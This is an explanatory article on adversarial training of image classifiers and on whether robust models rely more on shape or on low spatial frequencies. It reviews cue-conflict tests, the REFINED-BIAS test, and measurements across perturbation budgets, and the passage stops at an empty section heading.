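# Shape bias and low-frequency reliance in adversarially trained vision models

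## What are adversarial training, shape bias and spatial frequency?

Adversarial training trains image classifiers to keep giving the right answer when someone slightly alters an image to cause a mistake. Models trained this way also seem to rely more on an object's shape and coarse layout, and less on its texture and fine detail, than ordinary models do. This claim is based on two easily confused kinds of measurement, one comparing reliance on shape and texture and the other comparing reliance on coarse and fine detail.

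Most of the research uses ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and convolutional neural networks, which process an image through many layers of small filters. The usual test case is ResNet-50, which has fifty layers. These networks assign each class a probability. Training adjusts a network's weights, the millions of numbers it uses in its computations, to lower the loss, a number that is large when the correct class has a low probability.

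### Adversarial examples and adversarial training

An adversarial example is an image to which an attacker has made a small, computed change so that a model misclassifies it. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found such changes by searching for the one that most increased a network's error. People could hardly see the change, but it could also cause errors in a second network trained on different images. Salman and colleagues (2020), in *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, show a typical case in which a network correctly classifies a photograph of a pig but labels a nearly identical copy "airliner".

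One remedy is to train on the altered images. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, devised a fast way to generate them and used them to train a classifier of handwritten digits, which lowered its test error. The version that most later work follows comes from Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. Standard training looks for weights θ that make the average loss L small over images x with labels y. Mądry and colleagues put an attacker inside that average:

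$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\right]$$

Here δ is the alteration, a list of changes to pixel values, and S is the set of alterations the attacker may use. The inner maximum is the attack, which searches for the permitted δ that raises the loss most while the weights stay fixed. The outer minimum is the training, which searches for weights that give a low loss even in that worst case.

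Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so the attacker approximates it with projected gradient descent. The loop for one training image runs as follows.

1. Add a small random alteration that lies within S.
2. Hold the weights fixed and compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, which gives the direction in which each pixel value should move to raise the loss.
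3. Move the pixels a short step in that direction.
4. If the total alteration now lies outside S, project it back to the nearest point inside.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times.

When the limit applies to each pixel value separately, steps 2 to 4 amount to

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\left(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\,\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\right)$$

where α is the step size, sgn keeps only the sign of each gradient value, and Π is the projection. The training algorithm then computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, at the altered image, and updates the weights as in ordinary training. A theorem by Danskin justifies this for smooth functions: the gradient of a maximum equals the gradient at the point where the maximum occurs. Neural networks do not meet the theorem's conditions exactly, and the loop finds only an approximate maximum, but Mądry and colleagues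 found that the adversarial loss fell steadily all the same.

They also checked whether the loop misses much stronger attacks. For each of several images, they restarted it from 100,000 random points, and the final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. When they trained with attacks that take a single large step, at large budgets, the networks overfitted to the narrow set of images those attacks produce and remained vulnerable to the multi-step attack. On CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, they used seven steps. Each extra step adds computation because it requires its own forward and backward pass through the network.

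The size of S is the perturbation budget, written ε (epsilon), which researchers mainly measure in two ways. An L-infinity budget limits the largest change to any single pixel value. An L2 budget limits the total size of the change, calculated as the square root of the sum of the squared changes to pixel values. On ImageNet, typical budgets are 4/255 for L-infinity and 3 for L2, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1.

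A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. The L-infinity budget lets an attacker change every value by up to 4 of the 255 brightness levels. The L2 budget lets the attacker either spread the change evenly, at about 2 levels per value, or concentrate it and turn three pixels from black to white. A change that uses the whole L-infinity budget on every value has an L2 size of about 6, twice the usual L2 limit. Each budget allows some changes that the other forbids, so models trained under them learn to withstand different attacks.

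The recipes also vary in other ways. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, trained at L2 epsilon 3 with seven steps of size 0.5. Salman and colleagues used three steps, each two thirds of epsilon, and released models with L2 budgets from 0.01 to 5 and L-infinity budgets from 0.5/255 to 8/255. *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* (2025) still used their L2 models. Zhang and Zhu (2019), in *Interpreting Adversarially Trained Convolutional Neural Networks*, trained at up to L2 epsilon 12 on images of 224 by 224 pixels. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, studied four leading ImageNet classifiers, all trained with three steps at L-infinity 4/255, the budget that the public leaderboard RobustBench uses to rank its L-infinity models.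 A robust model, meaning any adversarially trained model, can therefore differ very little or a great deal from a standard model, which has the same architecture but was trained on unaltered images.

### Shape bias

A photograph of a cat contains both the cat's outline and its fur, so a correct answer doesn't show which one the classifier used. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) separated the two by using images whose shape and texture indicated different classes. They defined shape as all the contours that describe an object's three-dimensional form, both inside and around its silhouette. They defined texture as a region whose statistics are the same throughout, so a photograph crowded with bottles counts as a bottle texture even though a single bottle has a shape.

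Geirhos and colleagues first tested networks on images without texture. Standard networks did much worse than people on black silhouettes and edge drawings, but that might be only because such images look nothing like the photographs the networks were trained on. The researchers therefore built cue-conflict images, which look closer to natural photographs and combine the shape of one class with the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin.

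The tool for this was style transfer, which relies on a network that can already classify photographs. One picture supplies the content, defined as the network's responses at each location. These responses preserve the object's layout. A second picture supplies the style, defined as the correlations between different filters' responses across the whole picture. These correlations preserve the look of the skin or fur but not its position. An algorithm then adjusts the pixels of a new image until it matches the first picture's content and the second picture's style.

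The researchers started with 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds and 48 pictures of textures. Four standard networks classified all of these correctly. The pictures covered 16 everyday classes, made up of five animals (cat, dog, bird, bear and elephant), five vehicles (car, truck, bicycle, boat and airplane) and six household objects (chair, clock, bottle, knife, oven and keyboard). The researchers made five images for each pairing of a shape class with a texture class, or 1,280 in total. They excluded from the analysis the 80 images whose shape and texture belonged to the same class, which left 1,200 images with conflicting shape and texture.

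Ten people saw each image for a fifth of a second, followed by a patch of noise that limited further visual processing. They then had a second and a half to click on one of the 16 classes. The researchers gave them instructions that favoured neither cue and told them there was no right or wrong answer. The networks classified the same images, and the researchers mapped the networks' 1,000 ImageNet classes onto the 16.

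Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time. ResNet-50 did so 22.1% of the time, and the other three networks ranged from 17.2% to 42.9%. Another ten people, asked to ignore shape and report the texture, still showed a substantial bias towards shape.

The score behind these percentages is the shape bias. As Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, write it out,

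$$\text{shape bias} = \frac{n_s}{n_s + n_t}$$

where $n_s$ counts the answers that match the shape and $n_t$ those that match the texture. Suppose a model classifies the 1,200 images and gives 240 shape answers, 560 texture answers and 400 that match neither, such as "chair" for the cat with elephant skin. Its shape bias is 240 / (240 + 560), or 30%, although it named the shape in only 20% of the images. The 400 misses drop out, and a model with 24 shape answers and 56 texture answers would also score 30%, which is one of the objections Kim and colleagues raise against the measure.

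Misses, where the answer matches neither cue, are common. In *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019) report that their own ResNet-50 named the shape in 11.7% of cases and the texture in 48.4%, so about 40% of its answers were misses. Its shape bias was 19.5%, close to the original figure. *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression* (Jiang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) points out that any cue-conflict score measures which cue a model follows when the two disagree, which may differ from how much it relies on each in an ordinary photograph.

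Stylized images are made with style transfer, as cue-conflict images are, but they are a separate test. Geirhos and colleagues made Stylized-ImageNet by giving every ImageNet photograph the style of a painting picked at random from a collection of 79,434. The brushwork does not indicate any class, so only the shape's class is correct, and the score is accuracy. Cue-conflict images have two defensible answers, shape and texture, and the score is a ratio between them. A model can therefore raise its shape bias just by giving fewer texture answers, but it can raise its accuracy on stylized images only by recognising more objects.

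A standard ResNet-50 ranked the correct class in its top five for only 16.4% of stylized images, compared with 92.9% of ordinary ones. After training on stylized images, the same architecture reached 79.0% on them, and its shape bias on the cue-conflict images rose from 22% to 81%. The preference for texture therefore depends heavily on the training images and is not built into convolutional networks.

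### Spatial frequency

The second kind of measurement ignores objects and treats an image as a sum of waves. Each wave is a pattern of light and dark bands across the whole picture, and the Fourier transform calculates how much of each wave the picture contains. For a greyscale image of N by N pixels with brightness I(m, n) in column m and row n, it is

$$F(u,v) = \sum_{m=0}^{N-1}\sum_{n=0}^{N-1} I(m,n)\, e^{-2\pi i (um+vn)/N}$$

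The numbers u and v are how many cycles of light and dark fit across the picture horizontally and vertically, and the wave's spatial frequency is $k = \sqrt{u^2+v^2}$. F(u, v) is a complex number. Its size is the wave's amplitude, or contrast, and the square of its size is the wave's power, or energy. Its angle is the phase, which determines where the bright bands fall. A cycle needs at least two pixels, so a picture 224 pixels wide can hold at most 112 cycles across its width. *Chromatic and spatial image statistics predict infants' visual preferences* gives the line between sky and ground in a landscape as an example of a low-frequency structure, and the leaves on a tree as an example of a high-frequency one.

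Filtering removes some of the waves. *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets* (2024), for example, transforms the image and draws a circle of radius 40 around zero frequency. A low-pass filter keeps only the waves inside the circle, which leaves a blurred scene, while a high-pass filter keeps only those outside, which leaves thin edges and grain. Ordinary Gaussian blur is a low-pass filter with a gradual cut-off.

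Natural images hold most of their energy at low frequencies. The physicists Ruderman and Bialek, whose work Batterman and Woodward (2025), in *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions*, review, photographed trees, rocks and a stream in a New Jersey park and found that power followed the law

$$S(k) = \frac{A}{k^{2-\eta}}$$

where A reflects overall contrast and η was 0.19. Each doubling of frequency thus cut the power of a wave by a factor of about 3.5. The fall is often steeper: *A toolbox for calculating quantitative image properties in aesthetics research* puts the typical exponent for natural scenes at about 2.4, or a factor of about 5 per doubling. With that exponent, the waves of ten cycles or fewer make up less than 1% of all the waves in a 224-pixel image but carry roughly three quarters of the energy, leaving aside average brightness.

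This is because neighbouring pixels usually belong to the same object and have similar brightness, so brightness changes slowly over most of a picture and jumps only at the borders between objects. Ruderman showed this with a toy model of overlapping shapes, each a single shade of grey. If the apparent sizes of the shapes follow a power law, so that no one scale is special, the picture's spectrum follows a power law too.

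Jo and Bengio (2017) note in *Measuring the tendency of CNNs to Learn Surface Statistical Regularities* that, because image energy is so concentrated at low frequencies, a filter can remove many high frequencies and leave much of what people perceive. Energy is still a poor guide to visual importance. *Cortical Sensitivity to Visual Features in Natural Scenes* reports that the edges in natural images largely survived when the amplitudes were replaced with random ones and the phases were kept.

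Texture and high-frequency content overlap, but they are not the same. Fur, grass and fabric vary over short distances, so much of their energy is at high frequencies, and blur removes it. But a sharp outline also needs high frequencies. An abrupt step from dark to light is a sum of waves whose amplitude is inversely proportional to their frequency and never reaches zero, so a filter that removes the high frequencies turns the step into a gradual ramp. A coarse texture, such as the patches on a giraffe, can also be at fairly low frequencies when the animal fills the picture.

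Blurring a photograph reduces texture more than shape, but it damages both. When Jiang and colleagues blurred photographs, two measures of texture fell to 39% and 30% of their original values, and two measures of edge structure fell to 79% and 57%. In *What Can Style Transfer and Paintings Do For Model Robustness?* (2020), by contrast, photographs altered by style transfer contained more high-frequency energy than natural ones, even though their textures no longer matched their classes.

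A model can therefore favour shape and still depend on fine detail. The ResNet-50 that Geirhos and colleagues trained on stylized images had a shape bias of 81%, but it performed worse on blurred images than the standard network. On ImageNet-C, a set of artificially damaged photographs, its error score for out-of-focus images was 88.8, against 74.7 for the standard network. Geirhos and colleagues suggest that this may be due to the abundance of high frequencies in the paintings and a reliance on sharp edges.

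## Do adversarially trained models rely more on shape than on texture?

Robust models rely on shape more than standard models do in nearly every comparison since 2019. Whether a robust model also favours shape over texture depends on its perturbation budget, and models with small budgets still choose texture most of the time. Some researchers tested this by removing the texture or the shape from photographs and measuring how much accuracy a model lost, while others counted shape and texture answers on cue-conflict images.

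### Photographs without texture or without shape

Zhang and Zhu took the first approach in *Interpreting Adversarially Trained Convolutional Neural Networks*. They used CIFAR-10, Tiny ImageNet (64-by-64-pixel images in 200 classes) and Caltech-256 (about 30,000 larger photographs in 257 categories). On each dataset they trained eleven copies of ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, including seven trained on projected gradient descent attacks with various L-infinity and L2 budgets, two trained on the faster single-step attack, and one standard model.

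Zhang and Zhu trained the eleventh network as a control. Robust models are less accurate on ordinary photographs, so they might respond differently to altered images just because they are weaker classifiers. The control was an "underfitted" network, trained on unaltered images, with about the same accuracy as the robust ones. On Tiny ImageNet, the standard network classified 72% of ordinary test images correctly, the underfitted network about 60%, and the robust networks between 53% and 69%.

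They began with saliency maps, which mark the pixels that most affect a network's answer. For each image, they calculated how much a small change to each pixel would alter the log-probability of a class. They averaged the result over 100 copies of the image with random noise added, because a single map is usually speckled. The robust networks' maps were sparse and followed the contours of the object, even on stylized images. The standard network's maps were noisier and followed the object's shape less closely. This is at best suggestive evidence that robust networks rely more on shape, because a map shows where a network is sensitive but not what it recognises there.

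Zhang and Zhu also trained a network against attacks that warp the picture slightly instead of changing pixel values. Its maps differed from those of the other robust networks about as much as a standard network's did, and it resisted pixel attacks no better than a standard network. The shift towards contours therefore seems to come from training against small pixel changes, and other kinds of adversarial training may not produce it.

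For the accuracy tests, the researchers trained every network on ordinary images and tested it on altered ones. They scored each network only on images it had classified correctly before the alteration. This favors weak networks, which classify only the easier images correctly and so are scored only on those. The underfitted network has the same advantage, so it is a fair comparison for the robust ones.

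On stylized Tiny ImageNet, the standard network scored 7.25% and the underfitted one 7.16%. Eight of the nine robust networks scored between 18% and 21%. The ninth, which had trained on single-step attacks with a large perturbation budget, scored 15%. It had no resistance to multi-step attacks, a failure Mądry and colleagues had also seen. Low accuracy on ordinary images can't explain the gap between the robust networks and the other two.

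The gap was smaller on stylized Caltech-256, where the standard network scored 16.8%, the underfitted one 9.8% and the robust ones 19.8% to 22.5%. Larger budgets didn't help there, and the score fell from 22.1% at an L-infinity budget of 1/255 to 19.8% at 8/255. All the robust networks still misclassified more than three quarters of the stylized images in both collections.

The second alteration, which Zhang and Zhu call saturation, pushes each pixel value towards black or white. A pixel value v between 0 and 1 becomes

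$$v' = \frac{\mathrm{sign}(2v-1)\,|2v-1|^{2/p}}{2} + \frac{1}{2}$$

where p is the saturation level. At p = 2 nothing changes. At p = 8 a light grey of 0.7 becomes 0.90, and at p = 1024 it is almost pure white. Fine shading disappears while most contours remain and become sharper.

Robust networks had a much larger advantage here, and it grew with the perturbation budget used in training. At p = 1024 on Tiny ImageNet, the standard network scored 1.9% and the underfitted one 2.7%, while networks trained at L-infinity budgets of 1, 2, 4 and 8 out of 255 scored 10.8%, 14.5%, 22.7% and 34.0%. On Caltech-256, the standard network scored 20.0% and the four robust networks scored between 34.8% and 51.9%.

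Setting p below 2 reverses the alteration and pushes all pixels towards mid-grey. At the lowest level tested, every Caltech-256 network, robust or not, scored between 28% and 33%. So the robust networks' advantage at high saturation does not come from a general tolerance of altered images.

The third test destroys shape and keeps texture. Zhang and Zhu cut each image into a grid of patches and shuffled them. If robust networks depend on shape, they should now do worse than standard ones, and they did. The fairest comparison on Caltech-256 is between the underfitted network and the one trained at L2 epsilon 8, since both classified between 69% and 70% of ordinary images correctly:

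| Network | Ordinary accuracy | 2 × 2 patches | 4 × 4 patches | 8 × 8 patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 83.3% | 84.8% | 51.5% | 10.8% |
| Underfitted | 69.0% | 75.6% | 33.4% | 6.0% |
| Robust, L2 epsilon 8 | 69.8% | 63.4% | 22.2% | 8.5% |

With sixteen patches, the underfitted network scores 18 points below the standard one, so lower accuracy accounts for much of the robust network's shortfall. Adversarial training accounts for another 11 points. The network with the smallest L-infinity budget scores 35.0%, no worse than the underfitted one. Shuffling also adds straight edges where the patches meet, which might mislead a network that relies on contours, so the test may overstate how much the robust networks need the object's overall shape.

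Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring Adversarial Examples and Adversarial Robustness of Convolutional Neural Networks*, used a different method and also concluded that robust networks prefer shape. They estimated mutual information, or how much information a layer's output contains about the image, in networks trained on handwritten digits and small photographs. Mutual information is infinite for continuous values in an ordinary network, so they had to add noise or sort the values into bins. Their evidence is harder to interpret because the resulting estimates, they found, largely reflect how tightly the layer's outputs cluster.

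### Cue-conflict tests on ImageNet models

Zhang and Zhu did not adversarially train any network on ImageNet. They initialized their Tiny ImageNet and Caltech-256 networks with weights from ordinary ImageNet training. A shift toward shape on small datasets might not carry over to ImageNet, which includes roughly 150 kinds of four-legged animal that a model can often tell apart by their coats.

Chen, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020), in *The shape and simplicity biases of adversarially robust ImageNet-trained CNNs*, tested whether adversarially trained models rely more on shape than on texture by comparing standard and robust versions of ResNet-50 and two older convolutional networks, AlexNet and GoogLeNet. The robust versions were trained on ImageNet for 90 epochs at L2 epsilon 3, with seven attack steps of size 0.5. They were considerably less accurate on ordinary photographs, with accuracy falling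 from 76.1% to 57.9% for ResNet-50 and from 69.8% to 43.6% for GoogLeNet.

The researchers tested all six networks on the 1,200 cue-conflict images. For each of 16 everyday categories, they averaged the probabilities of the ImageNet classes that belong to it, and they took the category with the highest average as the network's answer. Depending on the network, 27% to 44% of answers matched neither the shape nor the texture in the image. Among the remaining answers, the share that matched the shape averaged about 25% for the standard networks and 67% for the adversarially trained ones.

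Chen and colleagues then tested whether this preference also helps when only one cue is present. For each architecture they took the ImageNet photographs that both versions classified correctly, between 17,693 and 27,343 of them, and altered these in four ways:

- They scrambled the photographs into 2 × 2, 4 × 4 and 8 × 8 patches and averaged the three scores.
- They stylized them with random styles.
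- They traced them into solid areas of black and white.
- They reduced them to silhouettes, using another network to find the object's outline. This test covered only the 16 everyday classes and accepted any specific member of the right one, such as "sandpiper" for a bird.

Each cell in the table shows two percentages, first for the standard network and then for the robust one.

| Network | Shape share, cue-conflict | Scrambled | Stylized | Black-and-white | Silhouette |
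|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 26.4 → 65.3 | 34.6 → 16.9 | 6.3 → 9.1 | 20.1 → 35.3 | 7.7 → 9.3 |
| GoogLeNet | 25.1 → 65.6 | 49.7 → 31.2 | 13.7 → 12.5 | 43.5 → 44.6 | 10.2 → 24.1 |
| ResNet-50 | 22.2 → 70.4 | 58.0 → 34.5 | 10.7 → 15.6 | 17.0 → 53.9 | 4.0 → 22.3 |

On the scrambled images, every robust network lost far more accuracy than its standard version, which agrees with Zhang and Zhu's result. The results are less consistent on the three sets of images without texture. Chen and colleagues write that robust models outperformed standard ones on all three, but in their table the robust GoogLeNet scored 12.54% on stylized images, against 13.74% for the standard one. That network was only slightly ahead on black-and-white images, as was the robust AlexNet on silhouettes.

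The shape share can mislead. GoogLeNet's rose by 40 points, about as much as AlexNet's, but the network became no better at recognising stylized objects. Even the best robust network correctly identified fewer than a quarter of the silhouettes.

ResNet-50 improved the most on all three sets without texture and on the cue-conflict images. Much of the later evidence comes from ResNets, so it may overstate the effect in other convolutional networks.

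### The effect of the budget

Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021), in *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, tested 52 models on cue-conflict images. Five were ResNet-50s released by Salman and colleagues, trained with L2 budgets of 0, 0.5, 1, 3 and 5. Geirhos and colleagues reported a "perfect relationship" between shape bias and the strength of adversarial training. The models with strong adversarial training had a higher shape bias than nearly all the others, which included vision transformers and models trained on up to 940 million images, but a lower one than people.

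Gavrikov and Keuper (2024), in *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*, measured the shape bias of the whole family of ResNet-50s that Salman and colleagues released. This selection from their results also includes accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs:

| Training budget | Shape bias | Ordinary accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21% | 75.8% |
| L2, 0.1 | 28% | 74.8% |
| L2, 0.5 | 41% | 73.2% |
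| L2, 1 | 48% | 70.4% |
| L2, 3 | 65% | 62.8% |
| L2, 5 | 69% | 56.1% |
| L-infinity, 0.5/255 | 37% | 73.7% |
| L-infinity, 1/255 | 45% | 72.0% |
| L-infinity, 2/255 | 54% | 69.1% |
| L-infinity, 4/255 | 62% | 63.9% |
| L-infinity, 8/255 | 72% | 54.5% |

Shape bias rises steadily with the perturbation budget under both the L2 and L-infinity norms, but only models trained with a fairly large budget give more shape answers than texture answers. Models trained at L2 epsilon 1 or L-infinity epsilon 1/255 still give more texture answers.

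Most of the early rise in shape bias comes with little loss of accuracy. At L2 epsilon 0.5, shape bias has nearly doubled, while ordinary accuracy has fallen by less than three points. These models were trained on ImageNet itself, and their results support Zhang and Zhu's underfitted control, because such a small loss of accuracy could hardly cause so large a shift. The tradeoff is worse at higher budgets, where going from L2 epsilon 3 to 5 adds four points of shape bias but lowers accuracy by almost seven.

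Gavrikov and Keuper compared these models with ResNet-50s trained in other ways, 48 in all. Only the model trained purely on stylized images had a higher shape bias, at 81%. A combination of two methods that distort the training images reached 52%, the highest of any non-adversarial method that didn't replace the textures in its training images. Training on images with added random noise reached 51%, so a large shift toward shape doesn't require adversarial training.

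Differences of five points between studies mean little, because the studies train their models and calculate shape bias differently. A robust ResNet-50 at L2 epsilon 3 has a shape bias of 70% in Chen and colleagues' results and 65% in Gavrikov and Keuper's. These are separately trained models, one with seven attack steps and the other with three, and Chen and colleagues also calculated their scores over the 16 classes. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) uses a third method, reporting the median of the shape biases in the individual classes.

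### How many images do robust models classify by shape?

All of these percentages exclude misses. Gavrikov, Keuper and Keuper (2023), in *An Extended Study of Human-like Behavior under Adversarial Training*, instead report the share of cue-conflict images that a model classifies by shape, counting misses as errors. They wanted to know whether the result of Geirhos and colleagues held beyond the one architecture and one norm it came from.

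They tested ResNet-18, ResNet-50 and a wider ResNet-50, in versions trained at nine L2 budgets, at five L-infinity budgets and without an attacker. They also tested three sizes of XCiT, a vision transformer, trained at L-infinity 4/255. A transformer combines information from distant parts of the picture even in its first layers, whereas a convolutional network such as ResNet starts with small neighbourhoods. All the models were run on 17 sets of altered images for which Geirhos and colleagues had collected human answers, including the cue-conflict images, line drawings and images with various corruptions.

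To compare the two norms, Gavrikov and colleagues paired budgets that left ordinary accuracy about the same, such as L2 epsilon 3 with L-infinity 4/255. The share classified by shape rose with the budget under both norms, and the norm made little difference. These are the shares at that pair of budgets:

| Model | Standard | Robust, L2 | Robust, L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 19.6% | 44.3% | 42.3% |
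| ResNet-50 | 17.4% | 44.0% | 43.1% |
| Wide ResNet-50 | 18.3% | 43.3% | 44.9% |
| XCiT-S12 | 25.6% | not tested | 46.8% |
| XCiT-M12 | not tested | not tested | 47.3% |
| XCiT-L12 | not tested | not tested | 48.8% |
| People | 77.6% | | |

Even the best robust model classifies fewer than half of all images by shape. The robust ResNet-50 with a shape bias of 65% does so for only 44% of images. People also score lower on this measure than on shape bias, where they reached 95.9%, because about a fifth of their answers match neither shape nor texture. Adversarial training closes roughly three fifths of the gap between a standard ResNet-50 and people in shape bias, but slightly less than half of the gap in the share of images classified by shape.

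The two measures together give an estimate of what happens to the texture answers. The models' percentages work out to whole numbers of images only if the set contains all 1,280 images, including the 80 whose shape and texture belong to the same class. If ResNet-50 gets those 80 right after either standard or adversarial training, it would name the shape in the other 1,200 about 12% of the time after standard training and about 40% after adversarial training. The 12% is close to the 11.7% that Hermann, Chen and Kornblith found for their own ResNet-50.

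Given shape biases of 21% and 65%, texture answers would fall from about 45% to 22%, while the share of images on which the models recognise neither cue would fall only from about 43% to 38%. These rough estimates suggest that shape bias rises both because robust models give fewer texture answers and because they name the shape more than three times as often.

Among the convolutional networks, size makes almost no difference to the robust models' scores. ResNet-18 has about 10 million weights and the wide ResNet-50 about 69 million, yet they score within a point of each other under L2 training. The transformers score slightly higher. XCiT-S12, which is about the same size as ResNet-50, leads it by 8 points before adversarial training but by only 4 afterward. Some of that remaining lead may come from the training recipe, because the robust XCiT models and the robust ResNets came from different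 research groups.

### Later tests

*The Shape of Events* (2026) compared nine versions of ResNet-34 on cue-conflict images. The adversarially trained version had the highest shape bias, at 57.2%, compared with 21.2% for the baseline. The study's own method is a form of distillation, in which one network learns to imitate another's outputs. The best model trained this way reached 48.7%.

The other methods rank differently than in Gavrikov and Keuper's study. Training on stylized images gave a shape bias of 42.8%, well below adversarial training, whereas their ResNet-50 trained only on stylized images had a higher shape bias than every robust model. Noise training gave 25.8%, about half of what it gave in ResNet-50. Adversarial training was the most consistent of these methods, raising shape bias substantially in both studies.

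Adversarial training also had side effects. Of the nine models in *The Shape of Events*, the robust one lost the most accuracy when the image colours were shifted, and it did worse than the baseline on 12 of 19 transfer-learning tasks. Cue-conflict scores can't show whether a model relies on colour, because they count every answer as shape, texture or a miss.

Every cue-conflict result since 2020 comes from all or part of the image set that Geirhos and colleagues built in 2018. The studies therefore agree about how robust models respond to these particular images, and a flaw in the images would affect every study.

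## Does the shape result hold up under better tests?

The shift toward shape is large and consistent on cue-conflict images, but it disappears on some newer tests. Robust models do name the shape in more cue-conflict images, so the scoring method alone can't explain the shift. They seem to have become better at using contours, but there is little sign that they recognise an object by how its parts fit together.

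### Three objections to the cue-conflict test

Kim and colleagues first object to the images. Style transfer may extract shape and texture that don't match what people see, and it gives no control over how much of each appears in the picture. For example, when it combines a keyboard with elephant skin, the skin hides the keyboard. The researchers asked 22 people to name both the shape and the texture in cue-conflict images. Participants named the shape correctly 78% of the time but the texture only 42%.

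The researchers also compared networks' accuracy on each shape class in cue-conflict images with their accuracy on edge drawings and silhouettes of the same class. Shape accuracy on the cue-conflict images tracked accuracy on edge drawings but not on silhouettes. A higher shape bias could therefore come from better use of local edges, without better recognition of the whole outline.

Their second objection is that shape bias is a ratio, so it doesn't measure how often a model identifies the shape or the texture. A model that names the shape in 8% of images and the texture in 2% has the same shape bias as one that names them in 80% and 20%.

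The third objection is that the test allows only 16 classes, while the networks choose among 1,000. If a network ranks "rabbit" first and "cat" second, the test can record "cat", because rabbits are not among the 16. Under this restriction, standard convolutional networks named the shape in 20% of images and the texture in 30%. With all 1,000 classes allowed, these figures fell to 4% and 21%.

In Kim and colleagues' own data, robust models still shift toward shape when all 1,000 classes are allowed, so the label set doesn't account for their results. The ratio doesn't either, because Gavrikov, Keuper and Keuper found that robust models also predict the shape class far more often when misses count as errors.

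Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, used a corrected score that also takes misses into account:

$$\sqrt{\frac{n_s}{n_s+n_t}}\times\sqrt{\frac{n_s}{N}}$$

Here $n_s$ and $n_t$ are the numbers of shape and texture answers, and N is the number of images. A standard ResNet-50 has a shape bias of about 21% and names the shape in roughly 12% of conflicting images, which gives a corrected score of 0.16. The version trained at L2 epsilon 3 has a shape bias of about 65% and names the shape in about 40% of these images, which gives a score of 0.51. Doshi and colleagues likewise found that their score rose with the perturbation budget.

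A better score can't answer the objection to the images themselves.

### Shape and texture in separate images

Kim and colleagues built a new test, REFINED-BIAS, in which each image contains only one cue. It covers ten classes that people recognise mainly by shape, such as clocks and hourglasses, and ten that they recognise mainly by texture, such as strawberries and brain coral. The researchers collected 300 photographs of each class, or 6,000 in total.

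To make a shape image, they cut out the object, blurred its interior to suppress the texture, and drew the remaining contours as white lines on black. To make a texture image, they cropped patches from inside the object, away from its outline, and rearranged them. They then discarded images that showed the shape or texture badly. People identified 99% of the shapes and 87% of the textures from a list of classes. Standard convolutional networks, choosing among all 1,000 ImageNet classes, averaged 46% on shapes and 63% on textures.

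The score gives partial credit for near misses. For each image, the network ranks all 1,000 classes, and the score takes the reciprocal of the correct class's rank. Shape sensitivity is the average over the N shape images:

$$\text{Shape-Sens} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{r_{\text{shape},i}}$$

Suppose a network sees four hourglass drawings and ranks "hourglass" first, second, fourth and hundredth. Its shape sensitivity is (1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.01) / 4, or 0.44, although its accuracy is 25%. Texture sensitivity is calculated the same way from the texture images. Shape preference is shape sensitivity divided by the sum of the two sensitivities.

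This preference measures something different from shape bias, because the two cues never appear in the same image. One image shows the outline of a clock, and another shows the surface of a strawberry. A network could recognise both cues equally well when each appears alone and still classify by texture whenever they conflict. Adversarial training could therefore change how a network classifies cue-conflict images without changing its score on REFINED-BIAS.

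Kim and colleagues compared a standard ResNet-50 with 12 robust ones released by Salman and colleagues, seven trained with L2 budgets and five with L-infinity budgets. On cue-conflict images, the robust models shifted strongly toward shape (p = 5.19e-05). The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if adversarial training had no effect. On REFINED-BIAS, the difference was not significant (p = 0.489). The table lists some of the sensitivities they report and the shape preference calculated from each pair.

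| Training budget | Shape sensitivity | Texture sensitivity | Shape preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.564 | 0.569 | 49.8% |
| L2, 0.05 | 0.668 | 0.550 | 54.9% |
| L2, 0.1 | 0.509 | 0.550 | 48.1% |
| L2, 0.5 | 0.515 | 0.548 | 48.5% |
| L2, 3 | 0.496 | 0.501 | 49.7% |
| L2, 5 | 0.432 | 0.506 | 46.0% |
| L-infinity, 0.5/255 | 0.607 | 0.539 | 52.9% |
| L-infinity, 4/255 | 0.501 | 0.514 | 49.4% |
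| L-infinity, 8/255 | 0.531 | 0.504 | 51.3% |

The 12 robust models have an average shape preference of 50.4%, less than one point above the standard model's. All of them are less sensitive to texture than the standard model, and nine are also less sensitive to shape. Kim and colleagues conclude that adversarial training doesn't increase a model's use of either cue. The results for models trained with large perturbation budgets fit that conclusion, but two models trained with small budgets, L2 epsilon 0.05 and L-infinity epsilon 0.5/255, were clearly more sensitive to shape than the standard model.

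The test does detect a shift in other models. A ResNet-50 trained on both stylized and ordinary photographs had a shape sensitivity of 0.73 and a shape preference of 59%.

### How much does the null result show?

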